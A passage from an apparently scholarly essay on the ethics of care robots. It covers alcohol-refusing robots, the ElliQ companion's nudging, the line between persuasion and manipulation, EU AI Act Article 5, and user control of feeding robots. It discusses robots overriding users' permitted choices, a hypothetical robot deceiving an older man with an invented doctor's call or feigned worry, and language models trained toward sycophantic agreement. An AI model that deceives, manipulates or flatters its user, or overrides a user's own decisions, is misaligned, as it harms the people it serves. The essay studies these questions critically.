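| 268 visitors to another Finnish library | Whether the patient died the next day of a sudden illness | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Again significantly lower |

Participants judged human and robot nurses about equally when they respected the patient's refusal. They disapproved more of the robot only when it used force, and the further details did not account for this difference. Participants also generally preferred a nurse who disobeyed the doctor to one who forced the medicine on the patient, except when the nurse was human and incompetent. They still preferred an incompetent robot to disobey.

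The team had first interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish care homes. The interviewer read them the version in which a robot uses force. They mostly reacted with aversion and fear, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot about the robot. The residents who needed the most care reacted slightly less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything. This might be tolerance, or the kind of adjustment Elster illustrates with the fox and the grapes.

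Residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought she would be worse because she would know what she was doing. Many others said a patient could at least ask her to explain or show some empathy. Their objection to the robot also applies to C-bot. It tells Mia why it will not bring her more alcohol, but she cannot get it to change the decision.

These findings seem to conflict with the poll, in which most respondents did not want a robot owned by someone else to serve Emma or Jack. Perhaps people object more to putting something into a person's body than to keeping something out of reach. The studies cannot confirm this, because they also differ in what the patient risks. The unwilling patient could recover without the medicine, while alcohol was making Emma worse. Laakasuo and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might have answered differently if they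 had compared the robot's options side by side. None of their experiments involved a robot that refuses to fetch something.

### Whether a craving is the person's own wish

The case for obeying Emma is weaker if her craving overrides what she really wants. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who hates his craving, with a willing one, who is glad to have it and would try to restore it if it faded. He held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped himself. He also described a "wanton", who does not care which of his desires he acts on.

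The robot may be taking Emma's side by refusing if she is an unwilling addict, but Frankfurt's account provides no reason to refuse if she is a willing one. The poll's description does not settle which she is, and a robot could not tell from her request, since both kinds of addict would ask for whisky in the same words. Her other remarks may not help much either. She may claim to her doctor that she wants to stop because she knows he hopes to hear it, and she may regularly regret her drinking in the morning and defend it in the evening.

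Ethicists also disagree about whether addicts can make competent decisions about their drug. Louis Charland argued in 2002 that researchers should not presume that heroin addicts can validly consent to a study that gives them heroin, because their compulsion affects that decision. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in 2006 that addictive desires are strong appetites that differ in degree from desires for food or sex, and that nobody has shown addictive desires to be irresistible.

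Foddy and Savulescu have the better starting point for designing a robot. The word "alcoholic" in Emma's file, like any other diagnosis, does not show that she lacks capacity. If she can describe what drinking is doing to her and explain why she would rather continue, she has given good evidence of the abilities most theorists require. As Jack's case shows, if a strong appetite were enough to discount a request, a robot could ignore much of what people ask to eat.

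Even if Emma rejects her craving, refusing her drinks does not treat it. A heavily dependent drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures, and Millar lists withdrawal among the harms that C-bot might cause Mia. An unwilling addict may therefore need to make a plan with her doctor for cutting down, which a robot could help her follow.

### Letting the user set the limit

Millar thinks that users should settle such questions themselves. He calls Mia's choice a hard case, in the sense that each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall. An engineer therefore cannot work out the correct answer on her behalf. Millar sets out four ways to design C-bot's limit:

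- Experts or designers choose the limit and tell Mia little about it.
- Experts or designers choose the limit and explain it fully.
- Mia chooses the limit in consultation with experts, after a full explanation.
- Mia chooses the limit alone, after a full explanation, and can override it.

Millar accepts only the last two. A nurse who visits a patient at home may recommend drinking less but does not normally control how much the patient drinks. C-bot is also supposed to let Mia live her normal life, which includes heavy drinking. Millar suspects that a manufacturer would restrict alcohol largely to avoid being sued. To protect the manufacturer, he would allow a test before each further drink, equivalent to getting up and walking to the kitchen. If Mia failed, C-bot could refuse, because she would have been too drunk to fetch another drink even without her injury.

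The test is ingenious, but it doesn't measure whether someone can still weigh a decision. A person with a high tolerance for alcohol might pass it while dangerously drunk. The test also depends on a "normal" condition that the robot can imitate. Mia was mobile until recently, but Emma cannot get to the kitchen even when sober, so the designer would have to imagine a healthier Emma and guess how much she could drink before she fell over.

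Millar also plays down the risk of another injury, arguing that Mia could hurt herself while drunk with or without C-bot. But without C-bot she would still be in hospital, and another fall could be much worse while her pelvis is healing. The added risk is a strong reason to explain the danger to her before she chooses a limit, but it does not show that the manufacturer should choose the limit for her.

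The larger gap in Millar's argument is that he treats heavy drinking as Mia's autonomous decision without considering whether her addiction affects it. Setting the limit with an expert partly addresses this, because they can talk while she is sober and the nurse can ask how much she wants to be drinking in a month. One respondent to the Open Roboethics poll similarly suggested that the patient and the doctor should go through the robot's programming together.

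### Telling the robot to refuse tomorrow

Suppose that on Monday Emma tells her robot to bring her no alcohol before Sunday, even if she later orders some. On Tuesday she orders a whisky. Philosophers call an instruction like Monday's a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

The best argument for refusing on Tuesday is that Emma made the rule herself. A drinker with working arms can pour the whisky down the sink or give the bottle to a neighbour. Emma needs the robot to do this for her, and a robot that always followed her latest command would deny her a kind of self-control that other people have. If she also disowns the craving, the robot carries out her considered decision by refusing.

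But Emma is also an adult on Tuesday, and she is the one who has to endure the shaking and the sleepless night. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during childbirth, even if she asks for it later. By the time she asks for it, she knows what the pain is like, which she could only guess before. Emma may have learned something too. If her doctor told her on Tuesday afternoon that she has a few weeks to live, she may no longer have a reason to give up alcohol.

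Some philosophers would defend the earlier decision by treating the later self as almost a different person. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving away the land he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Decades later he wants the land back. Parfit thought she might see her promise as one made to the young man, from which the older man cannot release her. But if the two are like different people, the young man needs some justification for controlling the older one's life. Emma is surely the same person from one day to the next, so she can make plans for tomorrow but can also revise them.

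A delay could give weight to both decisions. On Monday, Emma might specify that she can cancel the ban at any time but that the cancellation takes effect after 24 hours. If she cancels at nine on Tuesday evening, the robot keeps refusing until nine on Wednesday evening. This gives many cravings time to pass and still lets Emma act on a settled change of mind. One poll respondent suggested that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey. Emma would soon learn to get around that rule by repeating her request, which would not shorten a fixed delay.

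Edith, by contrast, never asked anyone to hold her to her instructions about her tablets, so her changes should take effect at once. Emma's ban is justified only because she asked for it, so the robot should set it up with her while she is sober and, if possible, without relatives present. It should also warn her about withdrawal and call for medical help if she shows signs of it. If stopping suddenly is dangerous, her doctor should be able to suspend the ban with her agreement. If she still wants the whisky after the 24 hours, the robot should bring it, because extending the delay for her own good would depart from her plan.

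## A companion robot that nudges its user

ElliQ is a tabletop companion robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It has no arms or wheels, so it can't fetch or withhold a drink, as Emma's robot could with her whisky. It influences people by talking to them, and starts a conversation several times a day. According to The Robot Report, its suggestions include drinking water, going for a walk and contacting the grandchildren.

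Intuition Robotics, the Israeli company that makes ElliQ, built the robot to change what people do. *Building a Companion* reproduces the company's code of ethics, which refers to the robot's power to "promote and drive human behavior change". Only some ways of using that power respect the user, even though the robot's suggestions seem to promote well-being without reducing autonomy, since the user can always say no.

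### How ElliQ times and chooses its prompts

Before ElliQ speaks, it estimates how likely its user is to respond, based on what it observes and what it has stored about earlier conversations and habits. This estimate is an "availability score" from 0 to 100 (Saslow, 2026, *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*). If the score is high, the robot speaks. If it is slightly lower, the robot shifts on the table, pulses its light or shows something on its screen.

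ElliQ then ranks a few dozen health goals, such as hydration, movement, rest and contact with other people. It picks one and looks for a personal memory to start the conversation with. In an example from the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, the robot mentions the stomach ache that kept its user awake and the friend she was worried about, then offers coffee or breathing exercises.

The score predicts whether someone will answer, not whether they want to be interrupted. A woman too polite to ignore a question could score highly all day. Without some other limit, the robot would talk most to the people who have the most trouble refusing.

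In its code, the company promises to limit how often the robot initiates interaction each day, but gives no number. It also rules out having the robot pose as a human or use the relationship to sell things. If a relative suggests a goal, the user must agree before ElliQ promotes it. *Building a Companion* adds that health professionals set some goals, such as medication instructions, once the user has connected them to the robot. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports the company's broader claim that the user must also consent to clinicians' goals. Agreeing once to connect with a clinic is much weaker consent than agreeing to each goal the clinic sets.

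Some users dislike being prompted at all. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, report that ElliQ's prompts surprised or annoyed some people, and that the robot best suits those who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Forget Gen Z* that even Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who enjoys ElliQ's company, sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

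### Who measured the effect on loneliness

New York State's Office for the Aging began giving older residents free ElliQs in 2022. By September 2023 it had delivered more than 300 of a planned 834, according to Fortune (2023). The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* reported the agency's announcement that the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%.

That wording suggests loneliness almost disappeared. However, the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) gives the company's 95% as the share of participants who reported feeling less lonely, so someone who went from very lonely to slightly less lonely would count towards it. Broadbent and colleagues add that New York's figure came from only 107 people, all of whom had kept the robot for at least 30 days. Intuition Robotics now advertises 94%, from the programme's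 third year.

Broadbent and colleagues surveyed ElliQ users across several programmes, and 173 of the 278 they approached replied. Of those who replied, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people. Even if none of the people who didn't reply felt less lonely, about half of those approached did. But there was no comparison group, so the survey cannot show that the robot was the cause. ElliQ also asked the questions itself, and people may hesitate to tell a companion that it has not helped them. Broadbent and colleagues, who include Skuler, say that randomised trials are still needed.

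Baycrest, a health centre for older people in Toronto, registered a randomised trial of ElliQ in which a control group waited for the robot. The registry entry lists the trial as completed, but Elizabeth Broadbent told The Robot Report that a randomised trial would be ElliQ's next step.

The best independent evidence therefore comes from other robots. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, or to no service. They analysed the 68 who finished, whose average age was 82. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 7-point difference that the researchers considered meaningful and had planned the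 trial around. Participants did not see or call friends and relatives significantly more often.

Human operators also wrote the robot's replies, so the benefit may have come from human attention delivered through a machine. Other results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people in which a care robot reduced loneliness compared with a control group, and another study in which the improvements were not statistically significant. ElliQ may well make many of its users less lonely, but nobody yet knows by how much, or whether a weekly phone call would work as well.

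### ElliQ in 2026

Intuition Robotics has shipped a few thousand ElliQs in the United States since 2023, mostly through public agencies and charities. Private buyers pay a $250 initiation fee and at least $40 a month. In 2026 Washington State's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, began to cover the robot for eligible people who receive long-term care at home. In October, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch were recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with an ElliQ for about eight weeks. Their leader, Melissa Morrow, told the Sealy Center on Aging that if the robot did not fit into someone's life, that would also be a finding.

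For some users, ElliQ supports a decision they have already made. Jan Worrell, who is 85 and lives alone on the coast of Washington State, wants above all to stay in her house. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot* (2023) reports that the robot and a medical alert watch gave her the confidence to cancel her deposit on an assisted living facility.

The company's customers increasingly include insurers, though, whose interests can differ from the user's. In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, Skuler says the company had to shift from describing how ElliQ helps older adults to describing what it does for a health plan. The robot now encourages users to complete check-ups and screenings that count towards insurers' quality scores. A screening may also benefit the user, but if the robot recommends it mainly because it improves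 an insurer's score, the user ought to know.

### From information to a false claim

Suppose Arthur, who is 81, has agreed with his companion robot that he should walk every day. The robot can try to get him out of his chair in several ways.

| Step | What the robot tells Arthur | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "It's dry outside until five." | Gives him a fact he can use |
| Reminder | "You planned to walk at three, and it's three now." | Brings his own plan to mind |
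| Default | "I've put a walk down for three every day. Tell me if you'd rather not." | Relies on people's tendency to leave plans as they are |
| Repeated prompt | "This is the fifth time I've asked. Shall we find your shoes?" | Makes staying in his chair tiresome |
| Emotional appeal | "I'll worry about you all evening if you stay in." | Makes him feel guilty |
| False claim | "Your doctor has just called. She says you must go out today." (Nobody has called.) | Makes him believe something untrue |

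The reminder and the default are nudges. The repeated prompt, like the kitchen robot's fiftieth warning, goes further than a nudge, but it is better described as pressure than manipulation because it hides nothing from Arthur.

Robert Noggle's 1996 article *Manipulative Actions* argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards they ought to meet. For example, a belief ought to be true, and guilt ought to respond to a real wrong. This suggests a test for locating the other boundary: a robot's prompt is manipulative if it works by giving the user a false belief or a feeling that the facts do not justify. The invented phone call fails this test, and so does the emotional appeal, since the robot will not worry. "Your daughter worries when you stay in" would pass if it were true and she were happy for him to know, because her worry gives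 him a real reason to consider going out.

Designers can check a prompt by adding its purpose to the wording and considering how the user would react. Arthur would probably accept "I've put the walk in your calendar because people tend to keep plans they have already made," but he might feel insulted by "I say I'll worry because it gets people out of the house."

An emotional appeal may still work after such an explanation and still be manipulative, because people can know exactly what a machine is and respond to its apparent feelings anyway. When firefighters delivered Worrell's ElliQ and called it "her", she corrected them to "it". Much later, when a storm cut the power and the robot slumped forward, she told friends that the sight broke her heart.

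### Borenstein and Arkin on robotic nudges

Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin asked in *Robotic Nudges* (2016) whether companion robots should nudge people towards treating others more justly. They took their idea of justice from the political philosopher John Rawls. Such a robot might encourage a child to share a toy or, like Nina's, press its owner to be polite. Because much of the benefit goes to other people, the usual objections to paternalism do not fully apply. Borenstein and Arkin point out that designers already shape behaviour through many ordinary products, but that this does not make the practice right.

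The three labels that Formosa applies to robots in general (opt in, opt out and no way out) come from their work. According to the company, ElliQ's wellness goals are opt in. Its habit of starting conversations is closer to opt out, because it does this by default and the user has to ask for quiet. Because an opt-out setting is a default, permission for later nudges comes partly from the user's inertia. This is a good reason to ask users for permission at the start and again after a few weeks, when they know what living with the robot is like.

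Agreeing to a goal also does not mean accepting every means of reaching it. Arthur agreed to walk more, and a reminder at three helps him do that, but he did not agree to let the robot make him feel guilty. A set-up conversation should therefore cover both which goals the robot may encourage and how hard it may press.

### Whether prompts change behaviour

Two controlled experiments suggest that a robot can help people keep to a health routine, but there is less evidence that this improves their health. In *Robots at Home* (2008), Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal gave each of 45 people who wanted to lose weight either a small robot coach, a computer with similar software or a paper log. People kept recording their diet and exercise for an average of about 51 days with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 with paper. Weight loss did not differ significantly between the groups.

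*Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Broadbent et al., 2018) reports a four-month trial of a home robot called iRobi, involving 60 patients with this lung disease. Half the patients had a robot that reminded them to use their inhalers and do breathing exercises. Electronic counters on the inhalers showed that these patients took 48.5% of their prescribed doses, against 29.5% in the control group. They also exercised more often. But hospital admissions and quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on either.

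The inhaler result matters more for Arthur than the high number of conversations ElliQ's makers report, because it measures what people did and compares them with people who had no robot. The robot behind that result also relied mainly on reminders and information. To defend guilt or deception, designers would have to show that these achieve something honest prompts cannot.

An honest prompt may work almost as well when people know its purpose. In *Nudging Healthy Food Choices* (2016), Floor Kroese, David Marchiori and Denise de Ridder studied three snack shops at Dutch railway stations. One moved healthy food next to the till, another did the same and put up a sign explaining why, and the third changed nothing. Both shops that moved the food sold more healthy products than before, but no fewer unhealthy ones, and the sign did not weaken the effect. Each condition had only one shop, so local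 differences could have affected the results. The results fit the study of end-of-life care in which defaults still worked after people learned about them. Neither study involved a robot, and both tested how choices were arranged, which is very different from appealing to someone's feelings.

### A robot's presence and a carer's persuasion

Arthur's robot turns towards him when he enters the room, so its advice about walking may be harder to ignore than a leaflet in a drawer. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026) cites a review of 65 studies which found that people generally view a physical robot more favourably than a virtual one, and sometimes perform tasks better with it. It also cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions from a robot more than from a tablet. The evidence on trust is less consistent, since other studies found no difference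 between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker.

The robot's apparent feelings add to this influence, and ElliQ's makers use them deliberately. The company told The Robot Report that the robot "projects empathy to foster collaboration and trust" and that this changes behaviour. On the day Worrell's robot arrived, it told her, "I was worried they'd deliver me to the wrong house!" This was obviously a harmless joke, but claiming feelings becomes a problem when the robot does it to get her to do something. The company's code bars the robot from deceiving users about its nature, and a robot that claims to worry in order to be obeyed breaks that rule even if it never claims to be human.

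However, human carers routinely persuade people. They coax, joke, remind someone for the third time and mention that the family will be upset, and few people think this violates autonomy. An older person may also find a robot easier to refuse. In the robot's first few days, Worrell turned down a game and a joke without having to think about anyone's feelings, whereas a resident who refuses an exhausted carer may worry about the next time she needs help. If robots are not allowed to persuade anyone, people like Arthur who live alone may get no encouragement.

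This comparison justifies much of what ElliQ does, but it doesn't cover the emotional appeal. When a carer tells Arthur she worries about him, she is usually telling the truth, and he can ask her why. She may learn that his knee hurts and drop the subject. A carer also influences only a few people, while a company can compare phrases across thousands of homes and keep those that produce the most walks. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three or four weeks. A robot may therefore remind, inform and encourage as a good carer does, but it should avoid appeals that are honest only when the speaker has feelings.

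### What language models and personalisation change

Older robots chose from prewritten sentences, so a care home could read them all before buying a robot. ElliQ now composes its conversation using several large language models, constrained by safety filters and fixed rules. It can answer Arthur's objections and adapt the suggestion to his knee, but no one can check every sentence beforehand.

Training also affects how such a model persuades. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers and train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this rewards pleasing the user now over helping them later, and tends to make models agree too readily. If Arthur claims that he is too old to walk, a companion robot may therefore warmly agree and keep him chatting in his chair instead of nagging him. The paper proposes an optional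 mode that developers would train for long-term well-being, with stated aims, reasons for any disagreement and a right for the user to overrule it. In this mode, Arthur could ask the robot to coach and challenge him one day and to follow his instructions the next.

Personal information may make persuasion stronger. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, a 2023 language model. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found much smaller gains from personalisation. Training and instructions aimed at persuasion had larger effects,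 but also made the models' claims less accurate.

Both experiments concerned opinions after a single conversation. A companion robot talks with its user for months and has far more information than the user's age and education. It may learn that Arthur gives in when he is tired, or whenever it mentions his late wife. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which the user chooses the settings, from personalisation, in which the robot works them out. If Arthur sets his reminders for the afternoon, he knows why they come then, but a robot that schedules them for nine in the evening because he resists least at that hour is using a weakness he may not know he has.

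The robot needs some personal knowledge to be considerate. It should remember, for example, that Arthur hates walking in the rain. The manipulation test still applies to how it uses that knowledge. Information about what Arthur values helps the robot give him relevant reasons, but information about when he is least able to refuse mainly helps it bypass his reasoning. Designers could let the robot choose suggestions based on what he values, and have it use information about those moments only to decide when to stay quiet.

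### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law already bans some forms of influence by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further conditions hold:

- The technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision.
- It materially distorts their behaviour, whether or not anyone intended this.
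- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It can apply without deception, but only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The clause therefore does not cover every prompt to Arthur just because he is old. The robot would have to exploit a difficulty that comes with his age, such as trouble spotting a deceptive offer when his memory is failing.

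The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025), which are not binding on courts, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects autonomy. The Commission also interprets the harm requirement strictly. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and quit smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort.

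The false phone call from Arthur's doctor is plainly deceptive, and it may well lead him to make a decision he would not otherwise have made. If he enjoys his walk and comes home safely, he has suffered no significant harm, and Article 5 probably does not apply. But if he has been dizzy all week and the pavement is icy, a serious fall is reasonably likely, and the same deception could breach the first prohibition.

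"I'll worry about you all evening if you stay in" is harder to classify. It is arguably a manipulative technique, and a lonely man of 81 may be especially open to it, so either clause might be relevant. A single walk would again cause no significant harm. But if the robot told him it would worry if he went out, and over several months he stopped seeing his friends, that could be unlawful, because the Act covers harm that builds up over time.

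ElliQ's programmes have run in the United States and Canada, so Article 5 would matter to its makers mainly if they brought it to the European market. Other duties would then apply. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analysed a chatbot that nudges stroke survivors to follow medical advice. They explain that most chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI, and that software in the middle or upper classes of medical device automatically counts as high-risk under the Act, which brings requirements such as human oversight. Small design choices, including whether the chatbot speaks first, can affect its classification. Intuition Robotics presents ElliQ as a consumer product, but that description may be harder to defend in Europe now that the robot assesses the risk of falls and alerts clinicians when a user's condition declines.

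Because Article 5 depends on significant harm, many benevolent lies fall outside it. It protects Arthur's health and savings better than his autonomy, so a manufacturer could comply with it and still sell a robot that deceives him every afternoon to protect his heart.

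## A feeding robot and who controls the meal

Arthur's robot can only talk to him, but a feeding robot moves a fork towards its user's face twenty or thirty times a meal, so its settings affect what happens to that person's body. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1.8 million Americans needed help with eating in 2010 because of a disability. People who eat with a carer's help can feel self-conscious, hurried or like a burden. A robot could spare them that, but it could also take over decisions that they used to share with the carer.

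### From the plate to the mouth

Nanavati and colleagues built a robotic arm that holds a fork and attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user controls it through a web page on their own phone or tablet, using touch, voice or a mouth-operated joystick. Someone else has to set up the robot and cut the food into bite-sized pieces. Each bite then goes through the same steps.

| Step | What the robot does | What the user can decide |
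|---|---|---|
| Choosing a bite | Shows a live picture of the plate and outlines the piece the user taps | Which piece to eat next |
| Picking it up | Selects one of seven fork movements to suit the food | Whether to accept the result or try again |
| Waiting | Holds the fork away from the face | When to eat, or whether to send the fork back to the plate |
| Approaching | Finds the face with a camera and moves the fork to the mouth | How fast it comes and how far from the mouth it stops |
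| Withdrawing | Returns to the plate | When it leaves |

By default the robot waits for the user between steps, but the user can let it continue on its own. It then approaches as soon as the camera detects a face at the expected distance, and withdraws once the fork looks empty. The user can pause it at any time and choose another option or steer the arm directly. Near the face, the arm also stops if it meets more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple.

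People who cannot move their necks need a robot that puts the fork inside their mouth. They cannot lean away from a bite they don't want, so they depend even more on a reliable way to stop the robot.

### What automation saves and what it takes away

Suppose Ruth, who cannot move her arms, is using a feeding robot at dinner with her sister. If Ruth controls every step, she can save the potatoes for last, pause to tell a story and stop when she is full. But she has to give several commands for each bite, and she cannot use voice control or a mouth joystick while talking or chewing. A fully automated robot would save her this effort. It might also be safer, because a tired person steering a fork near her own face can make mistakes. However, it might choose the next bite for her, bring it while she is talking and keep offering food after she has had enough.

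Some of these losses matter much more than others. Ruth probably doesn't mind who picks the angle of the fork, just as Formosa's Sally did not mind who planned the robot's route to her chair. Choosing the angle herself would mostly add effort. But most of what anyone decides during a meal is the pace, the order and when to stop. Pace also affects safety, since Ruth could choke if a bite arrives before she has swallowed the last one. Control over the pace can therefore protect both her autonomy and her health.

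### An early comparison of levels of automation

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested whether users would accept the extra effort. "Autonomy" in the title means the robot's level of automation. In the laboratory, a robotic arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, who chose the fruit in every version. In the low-automation version, they also chose whether the fork went into the fruit upright or tilted, how it approached the mouth, and when. In each of three partly automated versions, the robot made one of these decisions. The participants had already tried a fully automated version in an earlier session. Another eight people watched videos of an actor using the robot.

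In some trials, the researchers deliberately made the partly automated robots fail. Participants tended to prefer the versions without errors, and to feel more in control with the low-automation robot than with a partly automated one that made mistakes. They agreed that low automation took more effort than full automation. Partial automation did not reduce that effort, and participants did not clearly prefer it. None of the differences between automation levels was statistically significant.

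Participants said they could tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it properly about 25% of the time. At that pickup failure rate, a meal of 30 bites would take about 43 attempts, 13 of them failures. Nobody noticed the deliberate timing error, a five-second delay in the robot's approach.

The experiment is a poor test of how much people value control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned the robot to work with whichever fork angle a user picked, so the low-automation version never failed. The extra decisions were also mostly ones Ruth would happily give up. Participants' comments are more useful. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another preferred automation unless something went wrong, when he wanted the robot to ask him what to do next. Steering every movement was impractical.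 One participant who had used a similar arm without automation said that getting a piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes.

### Ten meals in one home

Nanavati and colleagues designed their robot with two men paralysed by spinal cord injuries, who are co-authors. The first, Tyler Schrenk, had long let only his mother feed him. He thought he could adapt to a robot because "it would be me feeding me". He died in 2023, before the team could test the robot in his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko took over his role.

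In the first study, Ko and five other people who need help with eating used the robot for a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Most rated it above their carers for control and independence. But it was slow, with typical bites taking between one minute and almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Usability ratings ranged from F to A+, and the F came from a man who could already feed himself with another technique. Researchers had to step in at least once during every meal, for instance to move the plate or restart the software.

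Ko then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He ate in bed on some days and in his wheelchair on others, so the positions of the plate, the robot and his face kept changing. Reflections and shadows sometimes disrupted the face detection so badly that he did not want the robot to approach by itself, because the fork might come near his eyes. Steering the robot to his mouth himself took many separate movements, so he adjusted its resting position until he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button press.

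Picking up food caused different problems. Damage in transit had shifted the camera, so the fork sometimes landed off-centre and the food rolled away. To correct for this, Ko sometimes let the robot move above the food, then paused it and steered the rest of the way himself. At other times he steered first and let the robot finish, or controlled the whole movement himself. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five of the ten meals. With a fixed level of automation, Ko would have had to watch the robot repeat its mistakes or steer every bite himself.

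He did not want control over everything. When the researchers offered to let him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he told them, "Totally automate that." He had also hoped to work while eating but could not, because he types by dictation, which he cannot do with his mouth full. But he called the robot "weirdly empowering" and said he would accept a meal three times as long if it spared him the frustration of how some people fed him.

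These ten meals show that variable automation can work for a determined user with a research team in the house. Ko had helped to design the robot, and the researchers set it up, cut his food and monitored the software. A less patient user might find so many options exhausting. The study still gives stronger evidence about control than the laboratory comparison does, because Ko had real reasons to take over each part of the task and hand it back.

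### Timing bites without commands

Having to give the robot commands is especially disruptive when eating with others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that participants preferred voice control when they ate alone and a screen when they ate with a carer, although some found that the screen also disrupted conversation. A robot that detected when to offer a bite would avoid this problem.

Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, tried this with a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone that picks up vibrations from the throat. From a second of chewing, talking and head movement, a program predicts *y*, the number of seconds until the user will want the next bite. The robot moves towards the mouth if

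*y* ≤ *τ*,

and stops if *y* is larger. The user chooses the threshold *τ*. Suppose Ruth sets it at six seconds. If she is chewing and the program predicts eight, the fork stays where it is. When she swallows and the prediction falls to five, it advances, and it stops again if she starts to speak. A higher threshold makes the robot more assertive.

Fifteen people without motor impairments compared this method with a robot that brought food every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouths. Thirteen ranked this method first overall. Participants felt about as much in control as when they opened their mouths to call the fork, with less physical effort. But one participant, using the same threshold as everyone else, complained that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

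Two people with motor impairments then tried the method at home and chose how assertive it would be. One picked the least assertive setting and the other the most, and both liked the result. The woman said it was much better than carers who offered her a bite while she was talking. Neither person tried the other two methods in this study, so their praise does not show that automatic timing is better than giving commands.

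The predictions are rough. For people whose data the program had not seen, it was wrong by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for simply guessing the average waiting time. The robot probably seemed considerate mainly because it kept checking and could stop at any point on the way. For the home tests, Padmanabha and colleagues removed its ability to stop in the last five centimetres, because earlier participants had accidentally stopped the fork by opening their mouths as it arrived. This is sensible for someone who is waiting for the bite, but someone who suddenly needs to cough has to be able to stop the fork there too.

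*Control Without Control* (2026) calls this method implicit control, in which the robot responds to natural behaviour instead of commands. It also presents a feeding system that adapts to signs of the user's feelings, which are harder to use deliberately. Ruth can stop the fork by talking, but if the robot slows down because she looks uncomfortable, she may not know what she did or how to undo it. Automatic timing should therefore come with an ordinary stop command that overrides it.

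### Feeling in control and being in control

Ko took over when he did not trust the robot near his eyes. A survey about other household tasks suggests that many people would want more control over more dangerous tasks. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people about four versions of a mobile robot with an arm. The first was fully automated, the second learned tasks from the user's demonstrations, a professional operated the third from a distance, and the user steered the fourth by remote control.

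Respondents rated how much control they would feel they had, on a scale from 1 to 5. A statistical model of their answers predicts the following scores:

| Version of the robot | Predicted feeling of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, then it acts by itself | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

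Having someone else program or steer the robot lowered the score more than automation did. The model predicts a higher score, 2.6, for respondents who trusted the remote operator.

For low-risk jobs such as watering plants and fetching the mail, respondents mostly preferred a robot that acted by itself, whether or not they had taught it. They overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies or fetched medication after surgery, and they ranked full automation last for both jobs. Feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother fell in between. Some respondents wanted a human, even a stranger, in charge of these tasks because they cared about the social side.

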